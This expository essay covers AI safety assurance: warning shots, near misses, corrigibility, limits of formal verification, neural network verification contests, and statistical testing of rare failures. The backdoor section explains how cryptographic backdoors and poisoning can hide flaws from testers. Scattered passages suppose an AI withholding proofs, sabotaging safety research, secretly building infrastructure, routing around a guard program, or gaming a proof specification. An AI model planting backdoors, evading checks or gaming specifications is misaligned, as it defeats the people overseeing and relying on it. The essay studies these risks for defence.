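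Sterri and Skjelbred doubt that it is permissible to make serious accidents more likely for the sake of a benefit that might never come. They also question whether the plan would work, since companies could dismiss a small accident as a glitch, a huge one might come too late, and a deceptive system might give no warning. In *Will there be warning shots?*, Yudkowsky and Soares call it a fantasy that a large enough shock would make the world respond sensibly. In their response to critics, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne say they support neither causing accidents nor, in the morally relevant sense, allowing them. They want people to be ready to push for a ban when an accident happens, which is a much more modest proposal than withholding safety work.

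### Near misses

A system might also be dangerous because its goals are nearly right, as Brian Tomasik argues in an essay on the website Reducing Suffering. A system whose only goal was to make paperclips might fill the universe with them, but it would have no reason to create minds for their own sake. A system with goals close to human values might create vast numbers of minds, and a small error in its goals could make their lives terrible. Tomasik calls this a near miss.

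In the simplest example, SignFlip, engineers give a system a perfect measure of human values, V, and tell it to maximize V, but an error reverses the sign and the system minimizes V instead. The more accurately the engineers have described what people value, the worse the result. Tomasik hopes the case is unrealistic, and suggests that error-correcting memory and independent teams could guard against it. But people do make such mistakes. In 2016, an aide to Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign called a fraudulent email "legitimate" after meaning to type "illegitimate", which helped hackers get into the campaign chairman's account, whereas a gibberish reply would have done no harm.

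MisconfiguredMinds is a little more realistic. People ask a system to create as many happy beings as it can, but its model of a happy mind is slightly wrong, so it creates minds with severe depression or anxiety. Tomasik expects far less suffering per mind than in SignFlip, because the suffering is a by-product, not the system's goal.

The danger is greatest for people who want less of something that is already rare. Suppose the future would otherwise contain a millionth of the suffering that is physically possible. A system that opposes suffering can remove at most that millionth, while a sign error could produce all that is possible. Giving the system this goal therefore makes things worse on average if the chance of a sign error is above about one in a million. The same calculation gives a threshold of one in a hundred in the climber's case. Tomasik calls the calculation simplistic and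 suspects that wider concern about suffering is still good, partly because it leads more people to study such problems, but is less sure about building that concern into an AI.

Tomasik plots near-miss risk against the amount of alignment research. With no research, the system's goals have nothing to do with human values and the risk is about zero. Perfect research prevents a near miss, so the risk is zero again. The risk peaks somewhere in between, so more research raises it before the peak and lowers it afterwards. The shape resembles the Laffer curve in economics, on which tax revenue is zero at tax rates of 0% and 100%.

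The two ends of the curve imply that there is a peak, but not how high it is or which side of it people are on now. Tomasik points out that the curve also omits every other source of suffering. A paperclip maker might run simulations of tormented creatures because the results were useful, while a system with nearly human values might refuse to. Other near-miss systems might misunderstand sentience and create fewer sentient beings. Tomasik has no firm view on which kind of system is worse overall, and recommends research specifically on avoiding near misses over simply doing more or less alignment work.

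### Whether value is fragile

Near misses matter most if small errors in a system's goals have large effects. *Value is Fragile* (Yudkowsky, 2009) argues that they do. One of its examples is a mind that shares human values except for a proper sense of boredom, so it repeats the same experiences while feeling that they are always new. Another mind makes real discoveries but places no value on conscious experience, so nobody is there to enjoy them. *Value fragility and AI takeover* (Carlsmith, 2024) defines fragility as the claim that slightly different values lead in importantly different directions under extreme optimization.

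Whether the argument holds depends on the kind of error. Imagine that people value two things, and that the worth of a future is the amount of one multiplied by the amount of the other. If there are 100 units of resources to divide, an even split is worth 50 × 50, or 2,500. A system that has learned to value only the first thing puts everything into it, and the result is worth nothing. A system that has learned to value both but slightly overrates the first might choose 55 and 45, which is worth 2,475, a loss of 1%. *Formalizing the fragility of values* likewise distinguishes most small changes, which have small effects, from reversing a sign, which is a tiny change with the worst possible result.

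Yudkowsky's claim that value is fragile is also weaker than Tomasik's. If value is fragile, specifying it partly right may do no good, because a dull or unconscious universe may be no better than one full of paperclips. But such a universe isn't worse either, so partial success does harm only if the error creates something bad, such as suffering minds.

Yudkowsky and Soares deny that alignment is all or nothing. In *Do you see alignment as all-or-nothing?*, a page on their book's website, they say that people could in principle build an AI with some tolerance for error if they knew what they were doing. But they think partial alignment is likely to be catastrophic, because an AI could behave well 95% of the time now for many reasons that wouldn't lead to a good future.

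### Whether a correctable system repairs its own faults

Christiano (2017), in *Corrigibility*, proposes an easier target, a *corrigible* system that helps people find out whether they built it correctly, fix its mistakes, stay informed about what it is doing and remain in control. Developers wouldn't have to describe everything people value, because once they got close enough for the system to want to be corrected, it would help them with the rest.

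An ordinary agent with a distorted version of human preferences would pass the distortion on to any successor it built. A corrigible agent that knew its overseer's preferences only roughly would still want its successor to share them, because it would know that the overseer wants the approximation to improve. Christiano calls the range of starting points that lead to this improvement a *basin of attraction*. In his view, developers would not have to get the agent exactly right at the start, as long as it began within that range.

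Christiano grants that value is fragile. If a system accepts correction only because it thinks it shares people's long-term values, even a slight difference in values could make it their adversary. The system he proposes would instead accept correction because its overseer wants it to at that moment. Christiano thinks a system could easily learn to do this, because it needs no detailed theory of human values to predict that people don't want it to lie to them, and a smarter system should predict this better.

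Suppose 10% of a system's goals are wrong. If each generation reduces the error by a fifth, about 1% is left after ten generations. If each generation increases the error by a fifth, it grows to about 62%. Christiano assumes that errors shrink once the system is in the basin. The fragility argument doesn't require errors to grow, because a more powerful system can do more damage with the same error.

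Gillen (2025) argues in *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* that only some of the errors would shrink. Gillen compares AI developers to shipbuilders who can test a new design only on a lake. The builders soon fix every leak, but the customer wants to know whether the ship will survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear. More lake tests won't answer that, so the builders need a theory of how the ocean differs. For AI, the equivalent of the storm is the point when a system has helped to run many research projects, improved itself and thought hard about its own goals. Developers can train away any bad behaviour they see, but they can't tell whether they have removed its cause.

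In the numerical example, suppose that developers cannot see half of the original error. The visible half shrinks from 5% to about 0.5%, while the hidden half stays at 5%. Tests then make the system look about ten times better than it is. This kind of partial safety work increases trust in the system without removing the hidden fault.

Asking the system to report its own faults may not help, because it too would be guessing about conditions it hasn't met. A commenter on Gillen's essay suggested that the system might notice a problem as it begins and warn people while still motivated to do so. Gillen agreed that this could happen but expects many such changes to be too quick for a warning, as when someone thinks about a habit and immediately sees no reason to keep it. The commenter pointed out that people who lose their religion often do so in stages. Gillen thought this was a decent analogy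 and agreed that catching the process partway can sometimes work.

Christiano acknowledges that some small changes would still push a system off course, and that a system that learned to be corrigible could fail in situations unlike its training. Evidence on either side is thin. Max Harms, who proposes making corrigibility a system's only goal, told Robert Wiblin in an interview that essentially no empirical work had tested that proposal. Wei Dai's *A broad basin of attraction around human values?* (2022) raises the question of whether human values have a basin of their own, which would make a near miss on values less dangerous too.

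Gillen concedes that every fault developers catch improves the odds a little, and that people looking for hidden flaws can imagine too many. Gillen still considers the iterative approach almost certain to fail, but sees one way it could end well. Engineers, or the AI agents working with them, would realize that they can't find and fix the remaining faults, pause development, and look for designs that let people read a system's beliefs and desires and verify that these are its real ones.

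## What mathematical proof can establish about an AI system

A mathematical proof covers every case that meets its assumptions, so unlike testing, it can rule out faults that appear only in conditions nobody can reproduce in advance. But someone has to state exactly what the proof should show, and the assumptions have to be true of the world the system will act in.

### Why no program can check all others

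Rice's theorem (1951) rules out a universal safety checker. It concerns *semantic* properties, which depend on what a program does rather than how its code is written. One example is whether a program ever deletes a file. If some programs have a semantic property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether that program has it.

The proof begins with the halting problem, which asks whether a given program will eventually stop or run for ever. Suppose a checker, H, always answered correctly. A programmer could then write a new program that reads the text of any program and uses H to predict whether that program would stop when given its own text. If H predicts that it would stop, the new program runs for ever; otherwise, the new program stops. When the new program is given its own text, it therefore does the opposite of what H predicts for it. So H is wrong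 about the new program, and no perfect halting checker can exist.

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, extend this to harm. Suppose someone had a perfect harm checker and wanted to know whether program T stops on input I. They could write a new program that first runs T on I, sealed off from the outside world, and then does something harmful. The new program does harm exactly if T stops, so the harm checker would also solve the halting problem, which is impossible. The proof of Rice's theorem is the same, except that a program with the property in question takes the place of the harmful step. (If a program that runs for ever and does nothing already has the property, the proof uses the opposite property.)

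Alfonseca and colleagues conclude that total containment of a superintelligence is impossible. They argue that such a system could run any program and would take the state of the world as its input. They think formal verification by proof works only for restricted programs, such as those that control trains.

### What the theorem leaves open

Rice's theorem means that every checker fails on some program. It doesn't rule out proving a particular program safe or building a checker that sometimes answers "don't know". An operator who runs only the programs that such a checker has proved safe will reject some harmless ones but won't run a harmful one. The theorem applies to phone apps as much as to superintelligence. A laptop, like a superintelligence, can run any program, yet people can still verify particular software on it. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from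 the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, says that the argument does not prevent practical safety work.

Alfonseca and colleagues used some very small programs to illustrate the difficulty. A five-state Turing machine is an abstract computer with only five internal settings besides "stop". According to the 2016 preprint of their paper, about 40 of these machines seemed to run for ever, but nobody had proved it. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) has since settled every case, with a computer-checked proof that covers 181,385,789 machines. Among the machines that eventually stop, the longest run is 47,176,870 steps. This result is only modestly encouraging, because it was the first such maximum determined in over 40 years, and some six-state machines run for more than 10<sup>36,534</sup> steps before stopping.

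Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, accept Rice's theorem but recommend building AI from parts that engineers have already proved safe, instead of checking an arbitrary finished system. In their simplest design, a judge program examines each output before it takes effect and replaces any that it rejects with a harmless default. The safety of the combined system then depends only on the judge's accuracy. If the AI's output is itself a program, though, Rice's theorem applies to the judge too, and the judge has to reject any program whose safety it can't determine.

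The filter also requires the AI to finish, because it judges the AI's output. A single pass through an ordinary neural network always finishes, but an agent runs its network in a loop that might never end. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the paper, suggests a fixed limit on the number of steps. A program with such a limit can read only a limited amount of input before it stops, so a computer could in principle test every possible input.

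In practice, a language model has far too many possible inputs to check one by one. If it works with 50,000 tokens (words or parts of words), there are about 10<sup>94</sup> sequences of 20 tokens, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. According to *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026), a verifier that can only feed inputs to a model and look at the outputs may have to try all of them. A workable proof has to use some structure in the inputs or in the model.

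### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose designing AI systems around proofs from the start. Their scheme has three parts:

- **A world model** describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world, and how uncertain those effects are.
- **A safety specification** states which effects are acceptable.
- **A verifier** produces a proof, which other people can check, that the system meets the specification if the world model is right. Where a full proof is out of reach, it may instead put an upper limit on the probability of a violation.

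The guarantee can cover a system whose inner workings nobody understands. An AI might submit a plan with a proof that the plan is safe, and a simple program would check the proof before letting the plan go ahead. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that tests can't justify the same confidence. They note that OpenAI spent months evaluating ChatGPT, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release.

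Any such guarantee is only as reliable as the world model. Suppose the model has up to a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong at each step. A flawless proof that a plan is safe for 1,000 steps then guarantees only about a 37% chance that it is safe in reality, because 0.999 to the power of 1,000 is about 0.37.

### One rule worked through

A specification that forbids an agent from damaging other people's computers has to define "damage" in terms of what happens to the machines. A ban on changing files on anyone else's computer would forbid sending email, which creates a file on the recipient's server. A ban on changes that the owner hasn't agreed to needs a definition of agreement, and most owners have never been asked. Neither ban covers a flood of ordinary requests that changes no files but makes a hospital's website unreachable. Engineers could instead use a measure such as the number of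 crash reports, but an agent could keep that number low by switching off the reporting. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge this problem, known as Goodhart's law, and conclude that a specification may need to be very accurate when the system is good at planning.

The world model has to predict what each message will do to the computer that receives it. A commenter on *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety*, a 2024 essay by Andrew Dickson, asks how anyone could prove that a program will never send a series of innocent-looking requests that happens to trigger an unknown bug in a database server somewhere on the internet. The proof would need the code of every system the program might contact. The commenter thinks proving that software is secure against attack is much more feasible, because the programmer has to describe only that software.

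Even with a perfect specification and world model, the verifier would have to cover every series of messages the agent might send, and the agent's choices come from a neural network with billions of parameters.

A narrower rule avoids most of these problems. Engineers could put a small program between the agent and the network and prove that it lets the agent connect to only three approved machines. They wouldn't have to prove anything about the agent itself. The proof assumes that the three machines won't pass the agent's messages on and that the hardware works as designed. Attackers have broken into formally verified systems through physical weaknesses in the hardware. The main drawback is that the agent becomes less useful, since it can't book a flight or research a market if it can reach only three machines.

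### Objections from practice

Dickson argues in *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety* that proofs apply to symbols, not to the physical world. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, engineers used a formal verification tool to show that certain bugs would not make the lander's software fail, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes around 20% of the risk to software. On those figures, about 40 in 100 missions would still fail even with perfect software.

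The problem is worse for living things. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest proving limits on the risk from any DNA sequence that a synthesis machine might produce. Dickson replies that the only precise way to predict a new virus's effects would be to simulate a whole human body, with its 36 trillion cells, for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered a single, deliberately simple cell for 20 minutes. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds compares asking for such a proof to asking for a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Dickson adds that customers can't easily check that a proof describes the system they are using, either a machine in front of them or a chatbot they reach over the internet.

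One reader accused Dickson of attacking a straw man, since Dalrymple and colleagues also propose much narrower guarantees, such as a DNA synthesizer that cannot make pathogens on a given list. This is a fair defence of the narrow proposals but not of the broad one, because a list can't include a pathogen that nobody has thought of yet.

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro, who wrote an earlier proposal for provably safe systems with the physicist Max Tegmark, answered Dickson in the comments. Omohundro mainly argued that engineers don't have to verify existing systems, because they can design new ones for verification. He also held that physics already has a complete set of laws for everything in ordinary human experience. Another commenter objected that someone who knew only those laws, and had never seen water freeze, could not predict how it freezes under pressure. Engineers use experimentally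 tested approximations to get useful predictions from the basic laws, and each approximation adds uncertainty to a proof.

Omohundro also described the more limited aim of protecting software, hardware and cryptographic keys against attacks by AI. This seems much more achievable, but a reader pointed out that a misaligned system might secretly build its own infrastructure. Omohundro agreed that hidden AI systems were potentially a huge problem.

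Dalrymple and colleagues also respond to the objection that the world is too complex to model. They argue that the most worrying AI systems are those that can reliably carry out complicated plans, and that if a system can predict the world well enough to do this, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This argument is reasonable for a fully capable system that plans a takeover, but weak for a near-superintelligent one that acts recklessly, because an agent can crash a server by accident without being able to predict anything about it.

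### What verifiers can prove about neural networks

Researchers can already prove some properties of neural networks, the kind of program behind nearly all current AI. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on an annual contest between verification tools. In a typical problem, the tool receives an image classifier and one photograph, and must either prove that tiny changes to the pixels can never change the network's answer or find an example where they do.

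The best tools calculate, layer by layer, upper and lower limits on the numbers that the network could produce for any allowed image. If the lowest possible score for "cat" is above the highest possible score for every other label, the network must answer "cat". Often the limits are too loose to show whether this is so. If x lies between 0 and 1, for example, a calculation that treats the two x's in x − x as unrelated puts the result between −1 and 1, although it is always 0. The tools therefore keep track of how quantities depend on each other, and if that isn't enough, they split the problem into smaller cases.

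The contest's problems included these:

| Network | Parameters | Property to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Safety certificates for controllers | 1,000–4,000 | A controlled machine that starts in a safe state stays in safe states |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | The network's turn advice is acceptable throughout a given range of situations |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | The label stays the same if each pixel changes by up to 1/255 of its range |
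| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | The label survives small changes to between one and all of 150,528 input values |

The proved property closest to what people mean by safety, that a machine never enters a dangerous state, has been proved for the smallest networks. The tools can prove it because two to six numbers fully describe the machine's state, and the rules for how those numbers change are given as part of the problem. The property proved for the large image classifier covers only small changes to particular photographs, so it doesn't establish whether the network labels other photographs correctly.

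More accurate networks can also be harder to verify. Ladner and colleagues describe a network that correctly labels 83.5% of the images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. For 66.0% of the images, a verifier could prove that the network would still give the correct label after small changes to the image. A wider version of the network labelled 85.4% correctly, but the verifier could prove this for only 60.3%. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, the verifier ran out of time on 14.3% of the images for the wider network and 6.6% for the narrower one.

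Verifiers also make mistakes. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong verdict or failed to supply a required example. The winner did so once, and the worst tool did so 955 times. Most tools treat numbers as exact, but computers round them, so the verdict in a very close case can depend on rounding. The organisers hope eventually to require a proof that other software can check, which is what Dalrymple and colleagues want from a verifier.

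Few of the contest's problems involve language. One uses a classifier that recognizes when someone is asking whether they are talking to a robot. A language model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and a network of about 4,000 parameters then labels the list. The tools prove that this network gives the right label to every list within certain limits. Nobody verifies the language model itself, and a new way of asking the question could produce a list outside those limits.

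Even small language models commonly have more than 7 billion parameters, over 50 times as many as the largest network in the contest. Researchers are trying to close the gap. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026), for example, applies to verification the methods that developers use to spread large models over many processors. But even with a faster verifier, someone would still have to define exactly which property it should prove.

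### Flaws that no efficient test can find

The networks in these contests come from people who want them to pass. Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues consider a dishonest supplier in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022). A *backdoor* is a planted flaw that makes a model misbehave when its input contains a secret trigger.

Their first method uses a digital signature, a code that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The supplier alters the model to check each input for a valid signature and give the supplier's chosen answer when it finds one. Testers who can only submit inputs and see the answers would have to forge a signature to trigger the misbehaviour. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient method can forge one, so the model passes any practical number of tests.

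An inspector who could read the model might notice the signature check. The second method hides the flaw even from someone who has the complete model and its training data. The supplier uses the prescribed training method and data, and tampers only with the random numbers used in training. Goldwasser and colleagues prove this for certain simple training methods, but not for those that produce large language models. Their result also concerns deliberate sabotage, and it is not evidence that ordinary training hides flaws this well by accident.

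In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) proves that one common kind of attacker can't get this protection. This attacker can affect training only through the labels on some of the examples, which show the model when to misbehave. If the model learns to recognize the trigger from those examples, a defender with as many labelled examples can learn to recognize it by running the same training. In Kaneko's experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the attacker's and the defender's success rose together when the trigger was learnable, and both did no better than chance when it was cryptographically hard.

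The defender still has to obtain examples that contain the trigger, which may be the hardest part. The proof also doesn't cover attackers who write the flaw directly into the weights or who control the random numbers, as in Goldwasser's method. So inspecting a finished model can't replace knowing who trained it and how.

### What changes when proofs are cheap

In 2024, Omohundro cited experts who expected AI to prove theorems as well as a human PhD by 2026. AI systems now write machine-checked proofs of major theorems, including Fermat's Last Theorem. Formal verification used to be rare largely because it needed so much specialist labour, and that obstacle is disappearing.

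Proofs are especially useful when people don't trust the AI that writes them. Dalrymple and colleagues compare finding a proof to finding a needle in a haystack, while checking one takes only a few hundred lines of human-written code. A misaligned AI could withhold a proof or pretend it couldn't find one, but a correct checker would reject any false proof it submitted. This partly addresses Carlsmith's worry that people may be unable to judge safety research that an AI could have sabotaged.

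AI could use this ability to rewrite old, insecure software and prove that the new code is free of whole classes of security holes. AI can also help to build verification tools. Vibecheck, whose makers had AI write its code, came a close second in the 2026 contest with no recorded wrong verdicts. Tegmark's talk *Provably Safe AI* describes a further step, which is to extract what a neural network has learned as ordinary code and prove that code correct. His example is a network that had learned to add numbers, a much simpler task than negotiating contracts.

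Developers still have to supply the specification. Fermat's Last Theorem can be stated in one line whose meaning mathematicians agree on, but even a simple program can be harder to specify. Suppose someone asks an AI for a program that sorts a list, with a proof that the result is always in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this requirement, and the proof is valid. The specification should also have required the result to contain the same items as the original. Rewarding an AI for producing proved programs encourages it to look for gaps like this one, which the proof checker will not detect.

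As Dalrymple and colleagues suggest, AI can help here too, by criticizing a draft specification or finding cases where two drafts conflict. But people still have to decide which draft matches what they meant, and they may not think of the case that matters.

World models are further behind. Dickson predicted that, except in theorem proving, AI would give formal verification major support only once it was superintelligent, if then. The exception was right, and the rest of the prediction has not yet been proved wrong. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) is mostly a research plan for agents that build formally analysable models of their surroundings as they learn. Yu (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, warns that accurate predictions alone don't make a world model safe, because errors in its observations, its memory or the information it passes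 to the planner can still lead to dangerous decisions. Better reasoning also can't replace missing measurements of, say, how a new virus affects people.

Hatfield-Dodds welcomes AI-written verified software but does not think it can replace work on AI safety. In the formula for expected harm, such software mainly reduces D, the damage from each uncaught fault. A proof that an agent can't reach the payment system rules out one kind of loss even if nobody knows p, the chance that the agent will fail. But an agent that makes payments needs that access, so its developers still have to estimate p by watching how it behaves.

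## How much testing can establish about rare failures

Developers usually estimate a system's failure rate, p, by giving it many tasks and counting how often it fails. This works well for common failures. A system that fails once in 100 tasks will fail about 100 times in 10,000, which is enough to estimate the rate to within about 20%. Rare failures are harder to measure because a test may contain none of them, and zero failures is consistent with many rates.

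### The rule of three

Suppose a system has the same chance p of failing at every task, and the tasks are independent. The chance that it completes n tasks without a failure is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. A tester who sees a clean record can rule out any p that would have made such a record unlikely. If "unlikely" means a chance below 5%, the highest p that remains is the solution of

(1 − p)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05

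Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

After 300 trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/300, or 1 in 100. This calculation is called the *rule of three*. The true rate may be far lower, but the trials don't show that.

To bound the failure rate at one in a million, a tester needs about three million trials without a failure. If people then give the system a billion tasks a day, that bound still allows up to 1,000 failures a day. If one failure occurs during testing, the tester needs about 4.7 million trials in total to reach the same bound.

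Published tests are often much smaller. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) cites a study that found no misgrading by a version of OpenAI's o4-mini in 2,800 runs. By the rule of three, that result is compatible with a misgrading rate as high as one in 930.

Developers could measure the near-superintelligent system's ordinary failure rate, p, much more easily than they could show that its fully capable successor is safe enough. In the earlier illustrative table, the near-superintelligent system has a serious fault once in 10,000 tasks, so a test of 100,000 tasks would reveal about ten. The fully capable system is safer only if its p is below one in 20 million, and showing that would take 60 million trials without a serious fault.

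Running at the same time, 10,000 copies of an agent could finish three million hour-long tasks in less than two weeks, but establishing a bound of one in a billion would take them 34 years. Someone also has to check each result for failure. At five minutes each, checking three million results would take one person about 125 working years. An AI grader is faster, but if it misses half of the failures, the true bound is twice as high as the calculated one.

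The measured failure rate also depends on what counts as a failure. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) compares a narrow definition, which counts only harmful answers, with broader ones. Counting gibberish as a failure raises the rate for GPT-OSS, which produced it 6.10% of the time, but hardly affects Gemma's. Counting cases where the model failed to refuse a request has a large effect on Gemma's rate (14.14%).

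### Aircraft, software and cars

Safety engineers faced this problem decades before language models. A common requirement for airliners is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that this requirement is reasonable. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that met it would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

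In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, published the same year, Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test for this. If a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, its first failure will come after ten billion hours on average. That is over a million years for one copy, or 114 years for 10,000 copies running side by side.

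Butler and Finelli also considered whether engineers could fix each bug they find and extrapolate the improvement. In one experimental program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% to under 0.1% over the first six bugs. If that trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the aircraft standard, and finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years.

Debugging has diminishing returns because the faults that cause the most failures tend to be found first. In a command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini describe, the total running time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th and 130th failures, but the expected time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. In some other large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running time.

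They also show how little a clean record says about the future. Suppose an observer begins with no idea of the failure rate and then watches a system run for t hours without a failure. The chance that it will run for another s hours without one is

t / (t + s)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, a system has only an even chance of running another 1,000 without one, and a 10% chance of running another 9,000. An observer can be more confident than this only if they had other reasons for confidence before the test. To conclude from a 1,000-hour test that the system will probably run for a million hours, the observer essentially has to believe it already.

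In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock did a similar calculation for self-driving cars. In 2013, there were 1.09 deaths on American roads for every 100 million miles driven. By the rule of three, self-driving cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show that they were at least as safe as human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour, would need about 12.5 years.

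Real cars would have some fatal crashes, so the researchers also asked how far the fleet would have to drive to measure its death rate to within 20%. The measurement would require 96 deaths, which at the human rate means 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years of driving. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so about four million miles without an injury would show that the cars cause no more injuries than human drivers. Road tests could therefore answer the question about injuries long before the one about deaths. The safer the cars became, the longer an accurate measurement would take.

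### What other industries rely on instead

Aircraft have been very safe even though nobody could test their software for a million years. Engineers get much of their confidence from knowing how things fail. They can test a beam with more weight than it will ever carry, and because strength varies smoothly with load, a beam that holds ten tonnes will hold five. Littlewood and Strigini note that software usually has no equivalent of load. It fails on particular combinations of events, which may not look difficult.

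Language models can behave the same way. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) tested OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b on many versions of a school mathematics problem that differed in details such as the numbers. About 82% of the model's failures occurred when the fraction of blue balls was 2/7. A tester would have had no obvious reason to include 2/7, and without it would have measured roughly a fifth of the true failure rate.

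Redundancy is another source of confidence. If three computers vote and each is wrong once in a million times, independently of the others, two will be wrong together only about three times in a trillion. This works well for hardware that wears out, because engineers can give each computer its own power supply and casing, but less well for design mistakes. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which programmers produced 27 versions of a program and ran them on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than independent ones would have. Littlewood and Strigini explain that this happens partly because some inputs are difficult for everybody.

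Even a slight tendency to fail together can undo most of the benefit of voting. If 1% of each computer's errors coincide with an error in each of the others, the vote fails about three times in 100 million, which is 10,000 times as often as it would if the errors were independent.

Industries also accumulate long operating records by changing a trusted design a little at a time and keeping each version in service long enough for its faults to appear. American telephone switches reportedly stayed within a limit of three minutes of downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990. AI developers often replace a model within months, and every part of the new one may be different.

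A developer's record of safe releases is weak evidence that its next model will be safe. Littlewood and Strigini show that an observer who starts with no knowledge of the success rate and sees n successes in a row should put the chance of another at (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten safe releases, the chance that the next one will be unsafe is therefore 1 in 12, or about 8%. Even this estimate assumes that the new model resembles the old ones.

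Some industries avoid the problem by relying less on software. Under British nuclear guidelines in the early 1990s, engineers could never assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, however good it seemed. Separate safety mechanisms had to provide the rest of the protection. Johnson and Butler's *Design for Validation* similarly recommends designing systems with few interacting parts, so that engineers can analyse their reliability accurately.

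Other rules require good practice instead of a numerical limit. The guidance on airliner software that Littlewood and Strigini quote set no numerical limit on software errors, because its writers found no method that could reliably show whether a program met one. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing for the most critical software but acknowledges that very high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate this way.

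The nuclear approach seems the most useful of these for AI. Testers can establish a failure rate of at most one in 10,000 with 30,000 clean trials, and a small program proved correct, as described in the previous section, could prevent the worst consequences of the remaining failures. But the two layers have to fail independently. Unlike a worn-out pump, an AI agent may look for a way around the program, so its failures may occur where the program offers the least protection.

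### Forecasting failures that have not happened yet

Even a test with no failures can give information about how close the system came to failing. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a model can give a safe answer to a question 9,999 times and a harmful one the next time. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of five fairly small models on 313 harmful requests. One of them, Llama-3.1-8B, gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests when it always chose the most likely word. When the researchers collected 10,000 randomly sampled answers to each request, the model gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of the requests.

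Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use such small probabilities to forecast what will happen at a much larger scale. Their method has four steps:

1. Measure the probability p of a harmful answer to each test prompt. If the harmful answer is a fixed sentence, the model's word probabilities give p directly, even if the sentence never appears.
2. Convert each p to a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
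3. Take the ten highest scores and plot them against the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high.
4. Draw a straight line through the ten points and extend it to rarer prompts.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with unusually large values, such as record floods. Suppose the riskiest prompt in 100 has a 1 in 10<sup>8</sup> chance of producing a harmful answer, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a 1 in 10<sup>6</sup> chance. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from 8 to 6. On the line, it shrinks by another quarter with each further tenfold increase in prompts, to 4.5 for 10,000 prompts and about 3.4 for 100,000. The riskiest prompt in 100,000 should therefore produce a harmful answer about once in 2,400 attempts, although the 1,000 test prompts probably produced none.

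Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the probability for the riskiest of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the correct value. Across all the test sizes they tried, 72% of the forecasts were that close. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they give developers false confidence. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that assumed a bell curve.

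These results assume that the test prompts and the later ones come from the same source, that users do not adapt to the model's answers, and that the ten highest scores are typical of the rarer prompts beyond them. The researchers checked forecasts for deployments up to 1,000 times the size of the test, but the billion tasks in a day are a million times the size of a 1,000-prompt test.

Later work found a serious weakness in the method. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) applied it to real prompts flagged as toxic and forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. One likely cause is that the test lacks a rare kind of prompt. If one prompt in 100 million is dangerous, a test of a million will probably contain none, while ten billion uses will contain about a hundred.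 If the common prompts carry little information about the dangerous kind, no method of extrapolating from them will help.

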